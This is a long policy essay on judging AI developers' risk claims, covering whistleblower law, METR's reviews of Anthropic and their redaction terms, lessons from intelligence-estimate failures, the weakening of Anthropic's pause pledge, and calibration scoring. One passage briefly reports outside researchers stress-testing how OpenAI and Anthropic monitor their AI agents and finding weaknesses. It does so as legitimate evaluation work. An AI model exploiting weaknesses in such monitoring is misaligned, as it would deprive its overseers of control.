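Some problems appear only after the meeting, and staff then need somewhere to report them. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them, so NASA collects the reports and removes the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. Such reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many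 pilots don't report their mistakes.

### What the law protects

Someone who takes a concern outside the company may need legal protection. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has forbidden developers of the most compute-intensive models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

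The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on older laws. It also covers only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

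Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and brief their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her without the report.

This law is poorly suited to disagreements over calibration. An employee who thinks the chance of danger is 15 per cent, when her company has announced that it is "low", may struggle to show a specific and substantial danger. She may have a stronger case under the part of the law that forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But that part excuses statements that a company made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which would cover a lot of sincere overconfidence.

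A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it went to committee. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would let someone who suffered retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay. Unless the bill becomes law, workers outside California depend on their own state's rules or on federal laws written for other purposes, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, so it would cover a warning about a dangerous system only if the warning also concerned what the company had told its investors.

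### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. The Wall Street Journal, cited in the Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. At least two had worked on safety. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Some of the alleged violations involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

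All three had recently posted about AI's dangers. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans, and Wang that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. These posts came before the dismissals, so they were not responses to OpenAI's charge.

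According to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, the BBC understood that OpenAI had not dismissed the workers for raising safety concerns, but it named no source. The workers could also have mishandled information and still been dismissed in retaliation, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. OpenAI's statement, as these outlets quote it, does not say what the information was or who received it, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was fair.

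Whatever the facts, other employees may conclude that talking to an evaluator is risky. A company could reduce that fear by stating in advance what staff may tell reviewers. Anthropic now encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

### What outsiders add

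An outside reviewer doesn't need the launch to go ahead, and can look for evidence that the company did not think or want to collect. METR sometimes does this by attacking a company's defences. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitors its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had run the same kind of test at Anthropic in the spring and also found weaknesses. A staff survey would probably have missed them, because the people who built the monitoring would have fixed any they knew about.

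Reviewers can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

But reviewers also have gaps in their expertise. In its February risk report, Anthropic assumed that AI research would give early warning of dangerous abilities in other sciences. METR thought this was likely but did not investigate it deeply, because it did not know enough about fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

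Outside reviewers also depend on the company for much of what they see. According to the passages thezvi quotes, METR held about fifteen interviews for its November assessment, under an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined to provide relevant information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR believed these two knew more about measuring the acceleration than anyone else at the company. That made them good guides, but a reviewer who learns a subject from the company's own experts may also pick up their assumptions.

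A reviewer can depend financially on a developer without being paid by it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and is funded by donations. But companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, which it needs for its research. A developer that disliked a review could offer less the next time, and METR would have no grounds to object.

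### Who decides what the public may read

METR's two big reviews of Anthropic in 2026 came with different terms, and a third set followed for a team that now works inside the company:

| | Review published in May | Assessment published in November | Team inside Anthropic, announced in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | Could redact any non-public information | Can redact narrow categories of information but cannot veto findings |
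| What METR may say about redactions | That they happened | That they happened, and whether its findings depended on them | That they happened, and whether it thinks they were justified |

Anthropic had more power in May, when it could veto publication, but it did not use that power. METR reports that the company made no redactions, and METR published a review that called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The veto may still have mattered, because reviewers who know that a company can stop publication have a reason to soften their criticism without being asked. METR said the process was still a pilot and that it aimed to move to terms without a general veto.

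In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic probably treated the May review differently because of its subject. That review was mostly about a staff survey, which would be of little use to a rival. The November review drew on figures for how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, how much computing power it uses and where its progress comes from.

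Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and worsen the risks that worried METR. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, he called this a trade-off and said the company was still weighing it.

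This is a serious argument, because a report that taught every developer how to double its pace would work against safety. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a particular case, since either is a reason to withhold the information.

METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR warned that after the redactions, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal." It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they cannot check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence well, which matters because much of it was ambiguous.

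Others could check the evidence without it being made public. A second team of reviewers could read the full report under the same promise of secrecy and say whether they reached the same conclusion. A government body could do so too, and thezvi repeats a suggestion that Congress subpoena the report. Either would check METR's judgement without giving anything to Anthropic's competitors.

### Evaluators inside the building

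Amodei proposed in September that AI companies take in outside evaluators permanently, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish during difficult negotiations, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries the Reuters account, cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that the company had become more open.

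Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can redact the same kinds of material from METR's reports, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If it keeps to those categories, it should be able to remove much less than in November, when it could remove anything not already public. How much it can remove will depend heavily on how broadly it defines the design of a model.

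Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The approval requirement covers more than the dangerous details that there are good reasons to withhold, so Anthropic can also block publication of SecureBio's findings about one of its most consequential judgements. Anthropic says it will consider better terms for SecureBio after the review.

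Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because Anthropic picked METR, while banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners. Working inside a company also has risks. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim of Columbia University studied supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks they supervised, and that many were afraid to contradict their own superiors. An evaluator who shares an office with a company's researchers for a year may learn a great deal but also grow reluctant to embarrass them.

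### Who should choose the reviewer

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Straits Times.

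The value of an audit depends heavily on what the auditors have to check. They might confirm only that a company surveyed its staff, wrote up the results and had the right executive sign them, and a survey as coarse as the one about Opus 4.6 could pass that check. Judging whether the procedure can detect danger is much harder than confirming that the company followed it, and requires a reviewer with technical expertise and access to the model.

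The GAO's guide to technology readiness assessments sets a higher standard of independence for helicopters and satellites. When someone has to decide whether a programme should go ahead, GAO wants a team of experts from outside the programme to rate it, so that neither its managers nor anyone else can sway the judgement. GAO wants this because it found optimism throughout government acquisition, and because managers' funding may depend on a good rating. Managers can still run informal assessments to plan their own work.

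Under GAO's system, a government agency orders the assessment before it spends its own money, so it has good reason to want bad news early. AI companies lack that advantage because they sell the models, decide whether to release them, and select the reviewers. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Those requirements remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a reviewer still has a conflict if they want to be invited back.

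An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much this can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

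The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each. Judging an AI model is also far less mechanical than measuring smoke from a chimney. Still, AI companies could copy most of the design by paying into a common fund, letting an outside body assign the evaluators, and having a second team repeat part of each review. The lottery may be the hardest part to copy because it requires a pool of qualified auditors, and Anthropic has so far found only one organisation for its highest tier.

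## Why estimates of capability do not reveal intent

An evaluator based at Anthropic can learn a great deal about what Claude can do. She may still not learn whether the company's leaders intend to release the next model, withhold it or give it to a government. Intent here means what an actor plans to do with a capability.

A capability usually takes months or years to build, and testers can often count or measure it. An intention may be hidden, may depend on what somebody else does, or may not exist yet. A leader can also change it overnight without altering anything a tester could measure. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this difference for decades, and inquiries and declassified papers show where they went wrong.

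### Secrets and mysteries

In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), Sherman Kent distinguished things that somebody knows but the analyst does not from things that nobody knows. Some Soviet official knew exactly how many Bison bombers the Soviet Union had. Perhaps nobody knew how many of a newer bomber it would have in five years, because its leaders might not have decided.

Analysts now call these two kinds of unknowns secrets and mysteries. A spy or a satellite can uncover a secret, but not a mystery, such as a decision that no one has made yet. Kent suggested asking a friend about next year's holiday, writing down the answer, and asking again a year later.

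Secrets can be hard to find too. American analysts had recently raised their count of another Soviet bomber, the Bear, by about 15 per cent. Looking harder could improve such counts, but it does not help with a mystery.

A chief executive may have already decided to release a model and kept the decision secret, or she may not yet know what she will decide because she is waiting to see her rivals' next products.

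### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) set out what American intelligence agencies agreed on 19 September about why the Soviet Union was sending arms to Cuba. The agencies knew that the deliveries were substantially improving Cuba's air and coastal defences. They inferred that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it, and that Soviet leaders recognised that an offensive base might provoke an invasion. They also considered medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage. But they judged that placing these in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet practice and policy, and thought a submarine base more likely.

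On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. The analysts had considered this possibility but dismissed it as too risky for the Soviets to attempt. Kent wrote that they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." They had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders understood the American mood as well as the analysts did.

Kent defended the estimate by pointing out that the analysts had no direct evidence of the missiles. The CIA circulated its first credible report of them on 21 September, two days after the estimate, according to Keeley's *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (2022). Kent also argued that no method could reliably predict a foreign leader's blunder. He is right that one wrong estimate does not prove poor calibration.

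But the Soviet plan was no longer a mystery. Lehman's *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (1962), an internal review, concluded that the Soviet Union must have decided by the spring to make Cuba a military base. The analysts substituted a theory of Soviet caution for the actual decision. The CIA's director, John McCone, drew the opposite conclusion from the same deliveries, suspecting that the Soviets had sent anti-aircraft missiles to protect something more valuable. According to *Telegram 77871*, dated the day before the estimate, senior officials already realised that those missiles might shield later developments from detection.

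Kent's reason for not revising the estimate is less convincing. He thought the reports that arrived before the photographs justified only softening "highly unlikely" and noting a new uncertainty, and his board did not normally reopen an estimate for changes of that size. But it is useful for a president to know that a forecaster's estimate has risen from 5 per cent to 20, even if the event remains unlikely.

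Kent also rejected the "worst case" estimate, in which an analyst lists everything an adversary could do and assumes the adversary will do all of it. He feared that officials would either stop listening or panic. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), a critique later published in the CIA's journal, concludes from the Cuban case that being aware of mental traps is not enough to avoid them.

### Egypt in 1973 and Iraq in 2002

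Israeli intelligence knew even more about Egypt's army in 1973 than the Americans had known about Cuba. It had detailed information about Egyptian war plans, and in early October it saw an exceptional concentration of forces along the Suez Canal. Military intelligence inferred that this was an exercise and judged war unlikely, but Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

The analysts relied on what Israelis came to call "the concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could counter Israel's air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This had been a fair account of Egyptian thinking, and it came partly from an excellent source. But in October 1972, President Anwar Sadat told his generals that he would fight with the weapons he had. He no longer needed to win back the whole Sinai peninsula by force, because a limited success could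 restart diplomacy. The Israelis correctly judged that Egypt could not defeat them, but wrongly took this to mean that it would not attack.

An earlier success may have made Israeli military intelligence more confident. In the spring of 1973, Egypt had also appeared to be preparing for war, and Israel took costly precautions, but military intelligence correctly said that an attack was unlikely. That success did not show that the concept behind that forecast was still true.

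In the American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq, analysts made the opposite error and inferred capability from intent. They knew that Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had deceived inspectors in the 1990s, and was buying high-strength aluminium tubes. They also remembered that after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found a nuclear programme far more advanced than the agencies had thought. They concluded that he had kept chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding the nuclear programme, although the State Department dissented on the last point.

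Analysts wrongly assumed that Saddam must be hiding weapons because he behaved as if he had something to hide. Iraq had destroyed most of its stocks in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that he had wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he still had them. The tubes were for ordinary rockets, as experts at the American Department of Energy had thought likely. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that analysts had come to treat the lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment, which meant that hardly any finding could have changed their minds.

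The Survey Group also thought Saddam hoped to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended. If so, the analysts were partly right about his intentions even though they misjudged his capabilities.

### Ukraine in 2022

American and British agencies judged Russia's intentions much better before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They warned allies months ahead, and six days before the attack President Biden said he was convinced Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. News accounts attribute this to unusually good access to Russian plans, so the agencies were probably uncovering a secret rather than solving a mystery.

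Their French counterparts saw the same troops gathering and reached a different conclusion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but as in 1962, analysts had trouble believing that a leader would make such a damaging mistake.

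The Americans misjudged how well Russia's army would perform, which should have been the easier question. Many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told senators in March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight, which he called a bad assessment. Analysts had counted Russia's tanks and battalions, but its performance also depended on supplies, command and the Ukrainians' determination. An AI model's test score likewise does not show how it would do against a prepared defender.

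### A rival panel can also be wrong

In the 1970s, some American critics thought the CIA paid too much attention to Soviet weapons and too little to Soviet aims. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts write competing estimates from the same classified evidence. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, often called Team B, which examined Soviet strategic objectives. It concluded that the Soviets were seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

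The panel had some basis for this, since Soviet military doctrine did discuss winning such a war. But it let its view of Soviet intent shape its estimates of Soviet weapons. It expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as they had by then. It found no evidence of a new submarine detector that did not rely on sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway.

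The panel was independent of the CIA, but most of its members already distrusted the Soviet Union. An AI company's critics could make the same mistake by appointing only reviewers who already think its leaders are reckless, and the company could make the opposite mistake by choosing only admirers.

### Why analysts misread intent

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who reviewed several intelligence failures for the CIA, put most of the blame on people's tendency to fit new evidence to what they already believe, usually without noticing. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the conclusion about Iraq was plausible given what analysts knew, but that they were far too confident in it. Better methods would have made them less certain without necessarily changing their answer. He wanted analysts to state their assumptions and ask what evidence could prove them wrong.

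Richard Betts was less hopeful about better methods. In a 1978 article, he argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous and every remedy has drawbacks. More warnings mean more false alarms, for example, and more dissent makes it easier for leaders to pick the answer they like. He thought the leaders who used intelligence made the worst mistakes more often than the people who collected or analysed it. He believed governments should plan for their estimates to be wrong.

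In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied what evidence people use to judge an adversary's intentions, comparing British views of Nazi Germany with American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, such as those from private meetings, while intelligence organisations inferred intentions mainly from military capabilities. The two groups could therefore disagree even if neither was biased towards a particular answer.

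These explanations lead to different remedies. If Jervis is right, an AI company should make its assessors write down what would change their minds. Betts's argument supports safeguards that still work if the assessors are wrong. Yarhi-Milo's findings suggest asking what each person bases their judgement on, since a chief executive may trust a rival after a friendly dinner while her testers judge the same rival by its models' scores.

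The Cuban estimate fits Jervis's account best, because the analysts' belief in Soviet caution outweighed everything else. But it also shows some of the habit Yarhi-Milo describes, since the analysts inferred a defensive purpose from defensive weapons.

### What staff can answer

Staff at an AI company are in roughly the same position as analysts who count bombers. They may judge well whether a model can plan a cyberattack, but most of them do not decide what happens to the model.

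Suppose staff correctly estimate an 80 per cent chance that the next model will have some dangerous ability. If there is a 5 per cent chance that leaders would release such a model without adequate safeguards, the chance of a dangerous release is 0.80 × 0.05 = 4 per cent. If the chance that leaders would do so is 60 per cent, the risk rises to 48 per cent. The risk can therefore differ twelvefold even when staff are perfectly calibrated about the model's abilities.

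The second figure is harder to estimate because it may depend on the first. Leaders might be more likely to withhold a very dangerous model, or more eager to use it inside the company. A government might also overrule them, as the Department of War tried to do over autonomous weapons.

Some planners respond by ignoring intent and preparing for whatever a model makes possible. This helps when safeguards take a year to build, because a leader can change her mind in a day. But it resembles the worst-case estimate that Kent disliked, and a company that treated every conceivable misuse as certain could not decide which safeguard to build first.

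### What a free statement can convey

An outsider could instead ask the leaders what they plan to do. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a self-interested speaker can convey through "cheap talk", meaning statements that nobody can check and that the speaker loses nothing by making.

In an AI version of their standard example, a company knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator hears what the company says and chooses how much freedom to give it on the same scale. The regulator wants the freedom to match the safety, while the company always wants slightly more, by an amount b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the freedom given and the freedom it wants.

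The regulator cannot take exact figures literally. If it did, a company with a model at 0.5 and a bias b of 0.1 would report 0.6. If the regulator began subtracting 0.1, the company would inflate its figure further.

The company can still credibly make a vaguer statement. If b is 0.1, it can say whether its model is above or below 0.3. The regulator then allows 0.65 if the company says "above" and 0.15 if it says "below", which are the midpoints of the two ranges. A company whose model is at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. Companies on either side of 0.3 do better by telling the truth.

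The largest number of different statements the regulator can believe, N, is the largest whole number for which:

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

| Extra freedom the company wants (b) | Different statements it can make credibly |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

A vague answer such as "low" may be the most that a company with a stake in the answer can credibly convey by its word alone. Demanding a more exact number helps only if someone can later score it or check the evidence behind it, because a misleading answer could then be exposed.

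The same reasoning applies to promises. A company that would pause a dangerous model and one that would not can both promise to do so, and both gain goodwill. On 11 September 1962, the Soviet government announced that the arms it was sending to Cuba were purely defensive.

But Crawford and Sobel's model covers a single conversation. Companies speak to the same public for years, so breaking a promise may hurt them later.

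### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

Anthropic made such a promise in 2023. The first version of its scaling policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still firmly promised that if a model in training matched or exceeded one that required stronger security, "we will pause training until" that security was in place. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could also propose changes, which needed only the approval of the company's board,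 in consultation with a trust set up to oversee the company.

Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. The removal did not change what Claude could do, so no test of the model would have detected it.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic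 no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

These reasons rest on a collective action argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses influence. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, and its footnote shows that it had foreseen the problem. The bigger change seems to be that governments had not acted, though Anthropic had hoped they would by the time its models became dangerous.

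The argument from ambiguity is weaker because, under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Uncertainty therefore did not stop the company from acting, although it made it harder to persuade others to act.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Because it dropped the structure openly, outsiders at least knew that its plans had changed.

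Anthropic's current promises to delay development depend on other companies. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. That promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will match their precautions, delaying development until it can. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause, wording that reflects an April clarification. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. An engineer with perfect knowledge of Claude could not say whether the company would pause, because that depends partly on what OpenAI and Google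 are doing.

Anthropic can also redefine the trigger. In July it specified that its research threshold would not be met if the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

In the same week that Anthropic dropped a safety pledge, it kept its limits on military use despite the War Secretary's demand. A general opinion of the company's honesty would have predicted only one of these decisions. Anthropic also delayed training its next model in November. Some critics concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but these decisions show that their conclusion goes too far.

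Even so, breaking the promise appears to have harmed the company little. The company attracted bad publicity, but nine months later investors valued it at about $2 trillion.

### Signs of intent that are harder to fake

A costly signal is an action that an insincere actor would lose too much by copying. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between sinking costs, which means taking a loss now, and tying hands, which means arranging to take a loss later if you break your word.

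A high price is not enough. Suppose that a company gains $2 billion if the public believes it would pause a dangerous model:

| Action | Cost to a company that would pause anyway | Cost to a company that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Gift to a public fund | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Pause rule that a court can enforce | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |

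Both companies would make the promise and the gift, because each costs less than $2 billion, but only the sincere company would accept the rule. Anthropic's recent contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which thezvi mentions, may be generous, but it is little evidence of whether the company would pause.

Commitments are therefore the best evidence, if someone other than the company can enforce them. Anthropic has moved slightly in this direction. Since April, the trust that oversees it has had to approve its outside reviewers and has been able to request reviews. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the board can still rewrite the scaling policy.

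Spending shows what a company expects to do. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. For Anthropic's total computing commitments, The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites a figure of $475 billion, most of which the company cannot cancel, while thezvi estimates roughly $800 billion.

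A company is unlikely to sign such computing contracts unless it plans to operate on an enormous scale. The contracts do not show whether it will use the computers to train new models, serve existing customers or run safety tests. But they do limit Anthropic's ability to take a long pause.

Anthropic's prospectus points the same way. In thezvi's reading, it says the company will not slow down alone and will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. Because a false prospectus carries legal risk, this is more credible than a statement in an interview. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that Amodei said on 25 November that "we may want limits" on AI that improves itself, but did not say where they should be. He may have a limit in mind and be keeping it secret, or he may equally not have decided, in which case even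 an outsider with access to every document in the company would not find one.

A developer's past conduct helps predict a later decision when that conduct was expensive and the decision is similar. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports a reply to a critic in which Amodei said that Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries. He also said that its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser ones. These choices continually lose Anthropic business, so they would be hard to fake for long. They are good evidence that it will keep filtering dangerous biology, but much weaker evidence that it would stop training a model while a rival was catching up, which could cost it far more.

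## How calibration is scored and tested

Outsiders can judge a company's forecasts by comparing them with what happened. To do this, they need a list of its staff's predictions, with probabilities, and a record of the outcomes.

### Building a calibration table

Suppose an engineer spends a year forecasting whether tests will find a serious fault in each new version of a model. She makes 50 forecasts and uses only two probabilities, 10 per cent and 70 per cent. An analyst groups the forecasts by probability and counts how often the tests found a fault:

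| Stated probability | Forecasts | Faults found | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All | 50 | 20 | 40% |

Her 70 per cent forecasts matched the outcomes exactly. When she said 10 per cent, faults turned up 20 per cent of the time, so her manager might do better to treat "10 per cent" as nearer 20.

Her average Brier score is 0.186, which is hard to interpret on its own. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split such a score into three parts:

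Brier score = base uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Base uncertainty depends only on how often the event happened, not on the engineer's answers. Tests found faults in 40 per cent of the versions, so base uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240. Someone who said "40 per cent" every time would get this score.

Discrimination measures how far each group's results were from the overall 40 per cent, with larger groups counting for more:

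(30 × (0.2 − 0.4)² + 20 × (0.7 − 0.4)²) ÷ 50 = 0.060

She gained this by telling risky versions from sound ones. It is a quarter of the 0.240 that perfect discrimination would have earned.

Calibration error measures how far each stated probability was from the result:

(30 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 20 × (0.7 − 0.7)²) ÷ 50 = 0.006

The three parts give 0.240 − 0.060 + 0.006 = 0.186. If she had said 20 per cent instead of 10, her score would have improved only to 0.180. Her main weakness is that she often can't tell which versions have faults, so better evidence about the models would help her more than practice with probabilities.

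The calibration error should not replace the table, because squaring hides whether a judgement was too high or too low. The error would also have been 0.006 if the tests had found no faults in the 30 versions she rated at 10 per cent. She would then have been too pessimistic, which is much less worrying in someone who judges safety.

### How many forecasts are enough

Fifty forecasts are too few to show that the engineer is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated person who gave the same answers would have an average calibration error of 0.006 from luck alone, the same as hers. If such a person gave each of 30 versions a 10 per cent chance of having a fault, six or more would have faults about 7 per cent of the time.

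The same calculation works for confident claims. This table shows how often someone whose 90 per cent claims really do come true 90 per cent of the time would do as badly as the result shown, or worse:

| Claims made at 90% | Number that came true | Chance of doing this badly by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 13% |
| 20 | 14 | 1% |
| 50 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.2% |

If someone claims 90 per cent confidence but is right only 70 per cent of the time, twenty claims are enough to show that they are overconfident, provided the results come out near 70 per cent. Twenty claims are usually too few to show this for someone who is right 80 per cent of the time, even though that person is wrong twice as often as they say.

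These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. If sixteen employees forecast whether one model will replace a junior researcher, the company gets sixteen answers but only one outcome. Asking more people improves the average answer, but checking calibration requires more questions.

### Why rare disasters escape the test

The numbers become much worse for small risks. Suppose a developer says that each release carries less than a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident. If the true chance were 1 per cent, the chance of n releases in a row without an incident would be 0.99ⁿ. To support the claim at 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs enough releases to bring this below 5 per cent, which takes 299:

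| Claim about each case | Cases needed, with no event |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 |
| Under 1% | 299 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Under 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single incident raises the number of cases needed to support "under 1 per cent" from about 300 to about 470. A company that released a model every month would need 25 years to collect 300 cases, and the last models would have little in common with the first. At the same confidence, twenty releases without a disaster rule out only a risk above about 14 per cent per release. If the event is a catastrophe, it would also be irresponsible to wait for the data.

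Scoring rules don't solve this problem. If someone says 0.1 per cent when the true chance is 3 per cent, the mistake adds less than 0.001 to their expected Brier score. Karger and colleagues list this among the problems of forecasting catastrophes, since forecasters have little reason to make fine distinctions that barely affect their scores. They suggest training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they can practise on probabilities below 1 per cent.

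Engineers can deal with the shortage another way. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a nuclear accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. Valves and pumps fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. But as Jackson and colleagues point out, this approach assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which doesn't hold well for a general-purpose AI model working on open-ended tasks.

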